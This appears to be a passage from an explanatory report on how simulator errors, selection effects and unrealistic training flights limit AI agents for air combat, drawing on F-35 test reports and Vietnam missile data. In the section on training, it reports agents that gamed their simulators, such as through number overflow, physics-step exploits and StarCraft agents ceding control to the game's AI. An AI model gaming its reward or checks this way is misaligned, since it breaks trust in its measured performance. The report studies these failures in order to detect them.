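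The agent can't respond to a missile hit, but it can see the effects of most errors in flight and respond to them. In the earlier turning example, the simulated jet turned 0.7 degrees a second faster than the real one, so a fixed series of commands left the headings 14 degrees apart after 20 seconds. If the agent instead compares its heading with the one it wants every second and removes a fifth of the error, the error levels off at 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 degrees. This feedback can't help if the jet is already turning as hard as it can, and if the simulator leaves out a delay that the real jet has, the corrections will come too late.

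An agent can sometimes tolerate a large simulator error. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a policy trained to fly a 2.9-kilogram aircraft into other drones. After the flight tests, the researchers discovered a programming error that had made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality. In those tests, the policy still passed through a stationary computer-generated target in five of six attempts and intercepted a moving one in four of eight. It also intercepted a real drone in three of six attempts, with the pilots taking over to prevent a collision.

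Training with aircraft properties that varied by up to 30 per cent probably helped the policy handle the error. The error was also fortunate because the real aircraft turned more easily than the simulated one. If the simulator had made turning too easy, the policy might have started its turns too late.

### Training favours errors that pay

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that average accuracy is the wrong goal for a simulator. A model can be 99 per cent accurate and still fail at one crucial moment that an agent learns to reach repeatedly.

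Suppose a simulator has too little drag in one narrow range of angles of attack, so a jet leaves a turn there 20 knots faster than it should. If human pilots make 1 per cent of their turns in that range, the average error across their turns is only 0.2 knots. But the extra speed helps win fights, so a trained agent might make 30 per cent of its turns there. The same simulator would then have an average error of 6 knots across the agent's turns.

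The best-documented case from aviation concerns landing on an aircraft carrier. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to develop software that would brake an aircraft smoothly with a cable. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the programs that score best. Almost at once, it produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs were applying a force too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

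Simulators also make errors because they calculate motion in steps. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, some of the swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in simulation twitched small body parts so fast that the calculation errors accumulated and pushed the creatures through the water at impossible speeds. Flight simulators also advance in steps, so engineers should be suspicious of an agent that moves the controls rapidly back and forth for no obvious reason.

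An agent can also exploit errors in a learned simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a neural network learned to imitate the video game Doom and an agent trained inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and it could make a fireball disappear as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Similarly, a fighter agent trained in a fast surrogate of a missile model might learn to "evade" missiles with a movement that works only because the surrogate predicts the missile's path incorrectly.

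Agents can exploit the rules around a simulation as well as its physics. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to learn combat in the game StarCraft II. The agents instead left the area where they had control, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), a paper on military command, reports that an agent sent armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. It adds that such agents can help engineers find faults in a simulator.

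No fighter programme appears to have published a comparable case. Pope and colleagues' agent took head-on shots at the human pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but the contest's simplified gun rules allowed these shots.

Engineers can catch some faults before training begins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends running simple scripted policies, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad, and checking for impossible results. It also lists common bugs, such as moving a vehicle twice in one step.

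A useful automatic check on a simulated jet is to track its energy height, *h* + *V*²/(2*g*), where *h* is altitude, *V* is speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. In still air with no thrust, energy height can't rise. If a simulated jet with its engine off starts at 6,000 metres and 250 metres per second and later returns to that altitude at 260 metres per second, the simulator has added energy equivalent to about 260 metres of climb.

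### Why the winner's score is too high

Even if no agent exploits a simulator fault, choosing the agent with the best simulated score tends to overstate how good that agent is. Suppose 50 agents would each win 60 per cent of their fights, and each one flies 100 simulated fights. By chance alone, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top agent will score about 71 per cent. If it flies another 100 fights, its expected score is 60 per cent.

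More simulated fights reduce this kind of error. If each agent flies 10,000 fights, the winner's expected score is only about 61 per cent. But the simulator's faults raise some agents' scores and lower others', depending on how they fly. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score will be about 11 points too high, however many fights it flies in that simulator.

Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile if the agents' true win rates differ. Suppose those rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points. The top scorer will score about 16 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real.

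Pope and colleagues chose their contest entry from 13 versions because it had the best record, with 134 more wins than losses in 300 simulated fights. The next best version had a margin of 126. If the fights were independent, chance would give each margin a standard deviation of about 14, so the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Selecting agents in increasingly detailed simulations, as Have Remy's developers did, helps because an agent that was lucky in a simple model has to succeed again in a different one.

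The training program makes the same kind of choice when it tests a policy every 1,000 episodes and saves the best version. Engineers should therefore score the saved version again on new starting positions and random seeds before they report its win rate. The new score removes the effect of lucky test runs, but only tests in another simulator or a real flight can show how much the first simulator's faults raised the win rate.

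### Where the flight data run out

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma, for models learned from data. Its bound has one term for the model's error on the collected data and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. Engineers can reduce the first term by fitting the model better, but the second grows as retraining changes the agent's policy.

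If the first agent makes only fast turns of up to 6 g, engineers can correct the simulator until it reproduces those turns almost perfectly, but they have no real slow turns at a high angle of attack to compare it with. If the simulator has too little drag in those slow turns, the next agent may learn to use them because they win more simulated fights. In a real flight, the jet would lose more speed in these turns than it did in simulation.

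Three rounds of such a loop might produce these invented results:

| Round | Average position error in playback of earlier flights | Win rate in simulation | Win rate in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 metres | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 20 metres | 72% | 58% |
| 3 | 10 metres | 81% | 59% |

The simulator matches the logs better every time and the agent wins more simulated fights, but the gap between simulation and flight grows from 5 points to 22. If the team flew too few fights to measure the last column, it would see only the two columns that show rapid progress.

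The loop can also correct itself, because the log of the second agent's flight includes the slow turns missing from the first log. If engineers update the simulator with that log before the agent changes again, the simulator will become more accurate in the conditions where the new policy flies. Whether the gap between simulation and real flight closes depends on how much the policy changes between flights and how much of its new behaviour each flight records. The racing drone Swift kept flying the same lap, so its second round of corrections changed almost nothing, but a fighter agent's behaviour can move much further from what its earlier flights recorded.

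The agent can also receive inputs in flight that did not occur in training. In van Hamersveld and colleagues' early tests, one input was the time since the start of the engagement. The clock kept running in flight while the operator switched the policy on and off, and the unfamiliar values made the policy behave unpredictably, so the team removed the input. Later, the drone turned away from its moving virtual target in two of eight attempts, probably because its tracking software produced distances far outside the training range.

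Some conditions may be missing from every log. Search notes that agents in the ACE flights received data about their opponent directly, so the logs from those flights may contain no false radar tracks.

### Predictions before the flight

The simplest safeguard is to write down what the simulator predicts before each flight. Engineers save the current versions of the agent and simulator, then record the range of values the simulator predicts at each test point, such as the speed at the end of a turn or the time to reach an intercept position. Otherwise, they can adjust the wind, fuel load or drag afterwards until the simulated flight matches the real one. Analysts made this kind of adjustment when they reduced the Iraqi guns' accuracy to match the result at 73 Easting.

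Suppose the engineers use the simulator to make 20 predictions, each with a range that should contain the real result 90 per cent of the time. About 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow. With accurate ranges and independent predictions, a result of 12 or fewer would occur in only about one in 2,400 such sets. DARPA wants the models in its AIR programme to capture uncertainty, and this would test directly whether they do.

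A recorded flight that wasn't used to fit the model provides a similar test without another take-off. Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew their drone three times to measure its aerodynamics. They fitted a model to the third flight and compared it with a ten-second segment of the second. The model followed the trend but had sizeable errors. These two flights gave similar estimates of how quickly lift rises with angle of attack, 3.11 and 2.85. The first flight gave 1.34, probably because the autopilot only estimated the angle, whereas a vane measured it on the later flights.

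A held-out flight by an earlier agent can't show whether the simulator is right about manoeuvres that only the new agent makes. It also stops being an independent test once engineers use it to choose between simulators. If they try 50 corrections and keep the one that best matches the held-out flight, that match will look too good for the same reason that the winning agent's score does.

The new agent's first flight is therefore the best check. After the engineers compare it with their saved predictions, they can use its log to correct the simulator, then test the simulator again on the next flight.

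### How well simulators predict real results

Engineers can also fly several agents and check whether their ranking in the air matches their ranking in simulation. No such comparison for combat aircraft appears to be public, but researchers have made many with robots that handle objects.

The studies use several measures to compare simulated scores with real ones. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means no linear relationship. Rank correlations compare only the order of the scores. *SimFoundry* (2026) also describes the mean maximum rank violation. This takes, for each policy, the largest real score difference among the pairs that the simulator put in the wrong order, then averages these values across policies. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real scores therefore adds little to the average.

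In November 2026, *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* compared simulated and real rankings of five robot policies and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.60. Five policies form ten pairs, so if there were no ties, the simulator ordered eight correctly and two wrongly. This is weak evidence that the simulator can rank policies, because a random order would do at least as well about 12 per cent of the time.

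*DREAM* (2026) found that success rates in a reconstructed scene were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, with one exception, but still ranked the policies largely in the right order. A simulator with such a consistent error can help engineers choose between two agents, but its raw score isn't a reliable measure of whether either is good enough to fly.

*RoboWorld* (July 2026) reports the highest correlation, a Pearson coefficient of 0.989 between its learned simulator's scores for eight policies and a leaderboard of real results. The agreement improved with more trials in more varied surroundings and tasks.

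In June, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators, using five robot policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One simulator's ranking of the policies matched the real ranking exactly when the researchers reworded the robots' instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed how the scene looked. Training the policies briefly in the best simulator raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, though the paper warns that too much of this training can hide how well a policy copes with new situations.

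*WorldComposer* (2026), from April, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

These results show that a simulator can predict real performance well, but engineers have to measure how well it does so for each simulator and each kind of change. A simulator can easily separate a good policy from a terrible one, but two successive versions of a fighter agent may differ by only a few points, so a high correlation between simulated and real performance may be harder to get in a replay loop.

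The correlation also determines how much simulated flights can add to a few real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 review, describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few runs made both in simulation and in reality. When the paired results were weakly correlated, the extra simulated runs did not make the estimate of real performance more precise.

A standard formula shows why. If ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same run, then *n* real runs plus unlimited simulated ones are worth at most about

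*n* / (1 − ρ²)

real runs alone. With a ρ of 0.9, the X-62A's 27 intercepts would be worth about 142. With a ρ of 0.2, they would be worth 28, even if engineers simulated a billion more.

### Using disagreement between models

Engineers can discourage an agent from relying on parts of the simulator that may be wrong. They train several models on the same flight data, as described earlier, and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree:

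adjusted reward = *r* − λ*u*

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *u* is the spread of the models' predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a slow turn earns 8 points but has a spread of 3, while a faster turn earns 6 with a spread of 0.5. With λ at 1, the adjusted rewards are 5 and 5.5, so the agent will learn to prefer the faster turn. If the slow turn really is better, the penalty will keep the agent from using it until a flight provides the missing data.

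Engineers can therefore use the same disagreement to choose the next test points. They should pick manoeuvres that the new agent uses often and where the models disagree in a way that would change who wins. A large disagreement isn't enough reason to fly a test point, because the agent may never go there or the difference may not affect the fight. If the models give different speeds at the end of the slow turn, the crew could fly that turn alone at a safe height before the agent tries it against another aircraft.

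Dann and colleagues train a second agent to find the policy whose simulated results are most wrong. Its reward at each step comes from an estimate of the simulator's error, so ordinary reinforcement learning can guide it to the worst faults. Engineers then collect real data on those faults, correct the simulator and repeat. In experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The experiments used a controlled two-dimensional task as the "real world", so collecting data posed no risk to an aircraft.

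## What training flights leave out

An agent could fly exactly as its simulator predicted and still be unprepared for combat, because the training flights that engineers compare with the simulator are partly simulated too. In training, pilots don't fire live missiles at crewed aircraft, and the opponent is a colleague who wants to keep everyone safe.

The most detailed public account of these limits comes from tests of the F-35 fighter, which used human pilots and no AI agent. DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's operational test office, reported on 89 mock missions over test ranges and 64 in a simulator. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report under the Freedom of Information Act, according to its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*. The censors removed most results but left much of the description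 of methods.

### Missiles that exist only in a computer

Pilots in the F-35 air combat trials fired no real missiles. When a pilot took a shot, range computers calculated the result, as on the older instrumented ranges, and the test controllers removed any aircraft that the computers counted as killed.

The log of such a flight therefore mixes measurements of what a real aircraft did with kills calculated by a weapon model. Suppose the model gives a certain shot an 80 per cent chance of a kill when the true chance is 40 per cent. If engineers replay the flight with the same model, the simulated results will match the log and they will find no error. More flights won't help, because their kills will come from the same model. The agent will therefore learn to take shots it should pass up.

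Simulated weapons also have no weight. Four AIM-120 missiles weigh about 1,400 pounds, roughly 5 per cent of the weight of a 27,000-pound F-16. With the same lift, a jet that pulls 6 g without them would pull about 5.7 g with them. If a training jet carries neither missiles nor inert copies, engineers could correct the simulator perfectly from its log and the simulated jet would still turn better than one armed for combat.

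The missiles in the F-35 trials were imaginary, so the missile warnings had to be simulated too. Software on the jet received the imaginary missile's position, calculated whether a sensor would have detected it and, if so, put a false track on the pilot's display. It could generate a radar track even with the radar on standby. It also assumed that every sensor was searching its widest possible area and that tracks were perfectly accurate.

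DOT&E judged that these warnings were very probably much better than the jet would get in combat, which sometimes biased results in the F-35's favour. The office could not say by how much, because safety rules prevent the live-missile tests needed to check the model. An agent trained on such flights could learn to rely on early warnings. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second leaves 20 seconds to react if the jet detects it 20 kilometres away, but only five seconds at 5 kilometres. Have Remy's agents also evaded simulated missiles, so their flights can't show how well they would cope with a late warning.

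### The missile record in Vietnam

The Vietnam War showed how wrong estimates of missile performance can be. US fighters relied on the radar-guided Sparrow and the heat-seeking Sidewinder. Histories of the air war often put the kill rates expected from pre-war tests at about 70 per cent for the Sparrow and 65 per cent for the Sidewinder.

In 1968 the US Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to investigate why its air-to-air missiles were performing so badly in the Vietnam War. His *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) covered almost 600 missiles that Navy and Air Force crews had fired since June 1965, and found about one kill for every ten attempts. The usual count for the Sparrow missile over the whole war is 612 firings, 97 hits and 56 kills, a kill rate of 9 per cent.

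The missiles' designers had mainly expected them to be used against bombers flying high and fairly straight, but crews in Vietnam fired them at small fighters turning hard at low altitude. The rules of engagement usually required crews to identify a target by eye, which kept them from using the Sparrow's long range and often left the target too close for the missile to guide properly. Crews had to fire early Sidewinders from behind the target, and the missiles could home in on the sun or hot ground instead. Many crews had little practice judging when a shot was within a missile's limits. Rough handling, damp and repeated flights also damaged the electronics, so some missiles failed even when the crew did everything right.

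The comparison is not entirely fair to the pre-war estimates, because they described missiles fired under suitable conditions, while the combat figures include shots that had almost no chance of hitting. A detailed model that included range and angle could have predicted many of those misses. But its builders would still have needed to know how often crews would take bad shots, and how reliable a missile would be after weeks of being carried under a wing.

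If an agent had trained with a kill rate of 70 per cent per missile, two independent Sparrow shots would have destroyed a target 91 per cent of the time in training. At the wartime rate of 9 per cent, they would have succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, since two missiles fired from too close are likely to fail together. The agent might have fired twice and turned towards its next target, leaving a live enemy behind it. This habit would have looked sound in logs from training flights if the range computer had also used 70 per cent.

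### Opponents who follow the safety rules

US fighter pilots generally must keep their aircraft at least 500 feet apart in training. The rules also forbid head-on gun attacks, set a minimum altitude and require everyone to stop when anyone calls "knock it off". The X-62A dogfights used a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

Logs of these training flights contain no opponent who risks a collision, escapes at treetop height or fires head-on. An agent could learn that other aircraft give way when it flies straight at them. It could also learn that a head-on pass is safe from gunfire, although agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials scored hits from that position. A reactive opponent that imitates the recorded pilots would have the same gaps in its behaviour, so thousands of re-simulations would reinforce these mistakes.

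Training can make opponents too bold as well as too careful. A pilot who "dies" in a mock fight loses only the exercise, and may continue an attack to get more practice. In combat, the same pilot might retreat at the first warning. Training logs probably contain too many fights to the finish, and an agent that learned from them might be poor at catching an enemy who leaves early or at recognising when it should leave.

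In the F-35 trials, US military pilots played the enemy in US aircraft, using tactics based on intelligence about foreign air forces. The test plan called for some opponents with the stealth and sensors of a modern fighter. Of the ten valid open-air trials in which F-35s defended airspace against crewed aircraft, only one included such opponents, and they were other F-35s. The other nine trials used older types such as the F-16 and F/A-18.

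The testers were also short of aircraft, so they sometimes let an opponent that had been shot down return as a new one. This happened five times in two trials. If engineers rebuilt such a fight without marking each return, the agent would see aircraft survive missiles that had supposedly destroyed them.

### Jamming, deception and damage

An enemy will try to blind the agent's radar with jamming, or fill its display with false targets. Air forces practise against both, but they limit what they transmit because jamming can disrupt civilian equipment and anyone listening can record a secret technique. Only two of the same ten trials included EA-18 jamming aircraft on the enemy side. DOT&E also lists as a limit of the open-air tests that friendly support aircraft could not jam the ground equipment that imitated enemy radars.

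The problem extends beyond the F-35. Schmidt (2024), then the head of the test office, told Congress that weak test facilities had significantly limited the office's assessment of a new electronic warfare system on the F-15. He said the same was true of all systems of this kind.

If nearly every track in the training data belongs to a real aircraft, an agent can do well in training by treating every track as real. If an enemy then surrounds each aircraft with four convincing decoys, only one track in five is real, and an agent that fires six missiles at random tracks will aim an average of only 1.2 of them at real aircraft. Engineers can add decoys to the simulator, but they have little flight data showing how convincing the decoys should be.

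Even when deception or confusion occurs in a real flight, engineers can learn from it only if they know what was actually there. In the F-35's trials against ships, the Navy did not provide the ships' positions or say which of their radars were on. Analysts therefore could not fully compare what the jets detected with what was actually there, or find the causes of the problems they saw.

Mock combat also leaves out partial damage. The range computer treats each aircraft as either destroyed or unharmed, but a real missile may knock out one sensor or jam a control surface. In Vietnam, 41 of the 97 Sparrow hits did not produce a kill. An agent trained only on undamaged and destroyed aircraft may ignore a damaged opponent that can still shoot, or fly its own damaged jet as if it could still turn at 6 g.

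Ordinary breakdowns do occur in training, but the log may not show them. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that unstable software can force pilots to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. It also reports that the aircraft's maintenance system can't record these restarts automatically and that pilots have often failed to report them. Engineers replaying a flight could mistake the loss of a track caused by a restart for the effect of enemy jamming or a weak radar.

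Real surprise is also hard to arrange. Test crews know a fight is coming, and controllers coordinate its start. An agent trained on such fights may never have had to work out whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken radio.

In July 2026, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who then managed DARPA's AIR programme, said AI had great potential to help people manage the complexity of combat beyond visual range, but that many hard questions remained about its performance and trustworthiness in "the extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". The programme aims to answer them by testing agents in realistic scenarios, but the lack of jamming, surprise and damage will limit what those flights can prove.

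### Making the flights more realistic

Real missile firings are the most direct way to correct a weapon model. During the F-35's initial operational tests, crews fired 18 AIM-120 missiles and eight shorter-range AIM-9X missiles at drones. They varied the angle of attack, the jamming and the target's countermeasures. Unlike simulated shots, such firings can reveal errors in a missile's simulated path and faults in how the missile works with the aircraft.

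Twenty-six missiles can't cover every kind of shot. Even if all 18 AIM-120s had succeeded, the 95 per cent upper bound on their failure rate would be about 15 per cent, and that bound would apply only to similar shots. The testers had no small supersonic drones. Every launch also stayed within approved limits, so the tests could not measure how missiles perform when a hurried pilot or a badly trained agent fires outside those limits, as crews often did in Vietnam.

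Air forces make training opponents more realistic with aggressor units, whose pilots specialise in flying like a foreign air force. The Navy opened its Topgun school in 1969 after Ault recommended better training in air combat, and instructors flew small, agile jets that behaved more like the enemy's. When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy shot down far more aircraft for each one it lost than before. The Air Force, which had no equivalent programme yet, improved little. The two services had different missions and missiles, so training may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still good evidence that pilots learn something useful from a different kind of opponent. An AI agent could learn from such opponents too. But aggressors still follow safety rules, and they can copy only the tactics that intelligence officers know about.

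Large joint exercises add more aircraft, radio traffic and confusion, but they often yield poorer data. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from 2021, reports that testers joined several exercises where the instruments for scoring simulated shots were not available, which limited the usefulness of the data. For replay, a messy exercise with poor records may be less useful than a simpler fight with complete ones.

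Engineers can also replace simulated parts with real ones, as in the X-62A's infrared intercepts. Other tests add more simulation to increase variety. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* reports that a virtual F/A-18 directed the two BQM-177A jets against two simulated enemy aircraft when Hivemind flew them in December 2025. Such a test can include opponents that the Navy doesn't own, but it can't show whether real ones would behave the same way.

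### The Joint Simulation Environment

The Pentagon decided that it needed a better simulator for the hardest F-35 tests. In a Navy briefing, *Joint Simulation Environment*, Smith (2018) said that crews could not carry out a significant share of the required test points on open-air ranges. The ranges lacked modern enemy weapons and could not present as many weapons as pilots would face in a war.

In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots sit in F-35 cockpits inside domes that display the view outside, and the simulated aircraft runs the real jet's software. Current and former military pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar domes. They can react to anything the F-35s do, and nobody is hurt if aircraft collide. Of the 64 test missions, 31 combined attacks on ground targets with fights against enemy aircraft and air defences, 22 were against cruise missiles, and 11 were defensive fights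 against crewed aircraft.

Building the F-35 simulator took far longer than planned. In 2015 the F-35 programme moved the work from Lockheed Martin to a government team and expected to finish in 2017, but the test missions did not take place until September 2023. One reason was validation, in which engineers compare the simulator with real flights, first one component at a time and then as a whole. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, developed tools to compare noisy flight-test data with the simulator's cleaner output, including the way the F-35 merges data from its sensors. Schmidt said data from the range instruments that score simulated shots were also essential for validation.

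DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from 2023, reports that the programme's executive committee approved the simulator for these tests "with limitations" while 65 known deficiencies remained. DOT&E reviewed the measures taken to address the deficiencies and judged the tests adequate.

DOT&E ultimately concluded that the simulator's mission results were more credible than those from the open-air ranges, mainly because the simulated threats were more realistic and more numerous. But the simulator could not predict in engineering detail how a radar or another system would perform once installed in the jet. Only flights could show that, and DOT&E wrote that the simulated missions would not have been credible without flight data. It also warned against extending the results to more advanced enemies or harsher conditions.

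The evidence strongly supports using flights and simulation together, but comparing simulation with flights can't validate everything. The test office says that the ranges and the simulator both represented air-to-air missiles in a similar way, with digital models. If both use the same wrong missile model, they will produce the same winner, and the match will look like validation. Engineers need independent evidence, such as live firings, to validate the missile model.

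A validated simulator also goes out of date. The 2023 missions used an early version of the F-35's software, and in a later report the test office expected the next version to be approved in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. People fly the simulator in real time, so it can't run the millions of fights that reinforcement learning may need. It would be better suited to a final test, in which an agent trained elsewhere faces human opponents and dense defences before it flies.

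### Learning from real combat

Combat recordings capture the fear, jamming and damage that training flights lack. Ukraine has the largest known collection. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored 2 million hours of footage since 2022. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, described the archive as material for teaching AI about tactics and targets.

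Most of the video comes from small drones watching or attacking targets on the ground, so it shows little about how fighters turn or how pilots evade missiles. It also lacks much of the data engineers need to replay a flight. A camera records a target's direction but not its distance, as with the Navy video of the unidentified object. Unless the crew also saved the commands sent to the drone and its flight data, engineers can't tell whether the drone missed because of wind, jamming or pilot error.

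The recordings are also a biased sample. Suppose crews launch 100 attacks, jamming cuts the video in 40 of them before the final approach, and all 40 miss. If 30 of the other 60 hit, the complete videos show a success rate of 50 per cent, although the true rate is 30 per cent. An agent trained only on those videos would have hardly any examples of the jamming most likely to defeat it. Ukraine also awards units points for hits proven on video, which gives crews much more reason to submit successes than failures.

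Old recordings can also mislead engineers, because both sides keep changing their methods. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which became common after 2024, keep sending video through radio jamming that would have cut off the video from earlier models. Engineers can reduce these biases by recording every launch, including the drones that disappeared, along with the date, the equipment and the last known position. They could then count a lost signal as an outcome, even if they never learn what happened to the drone.
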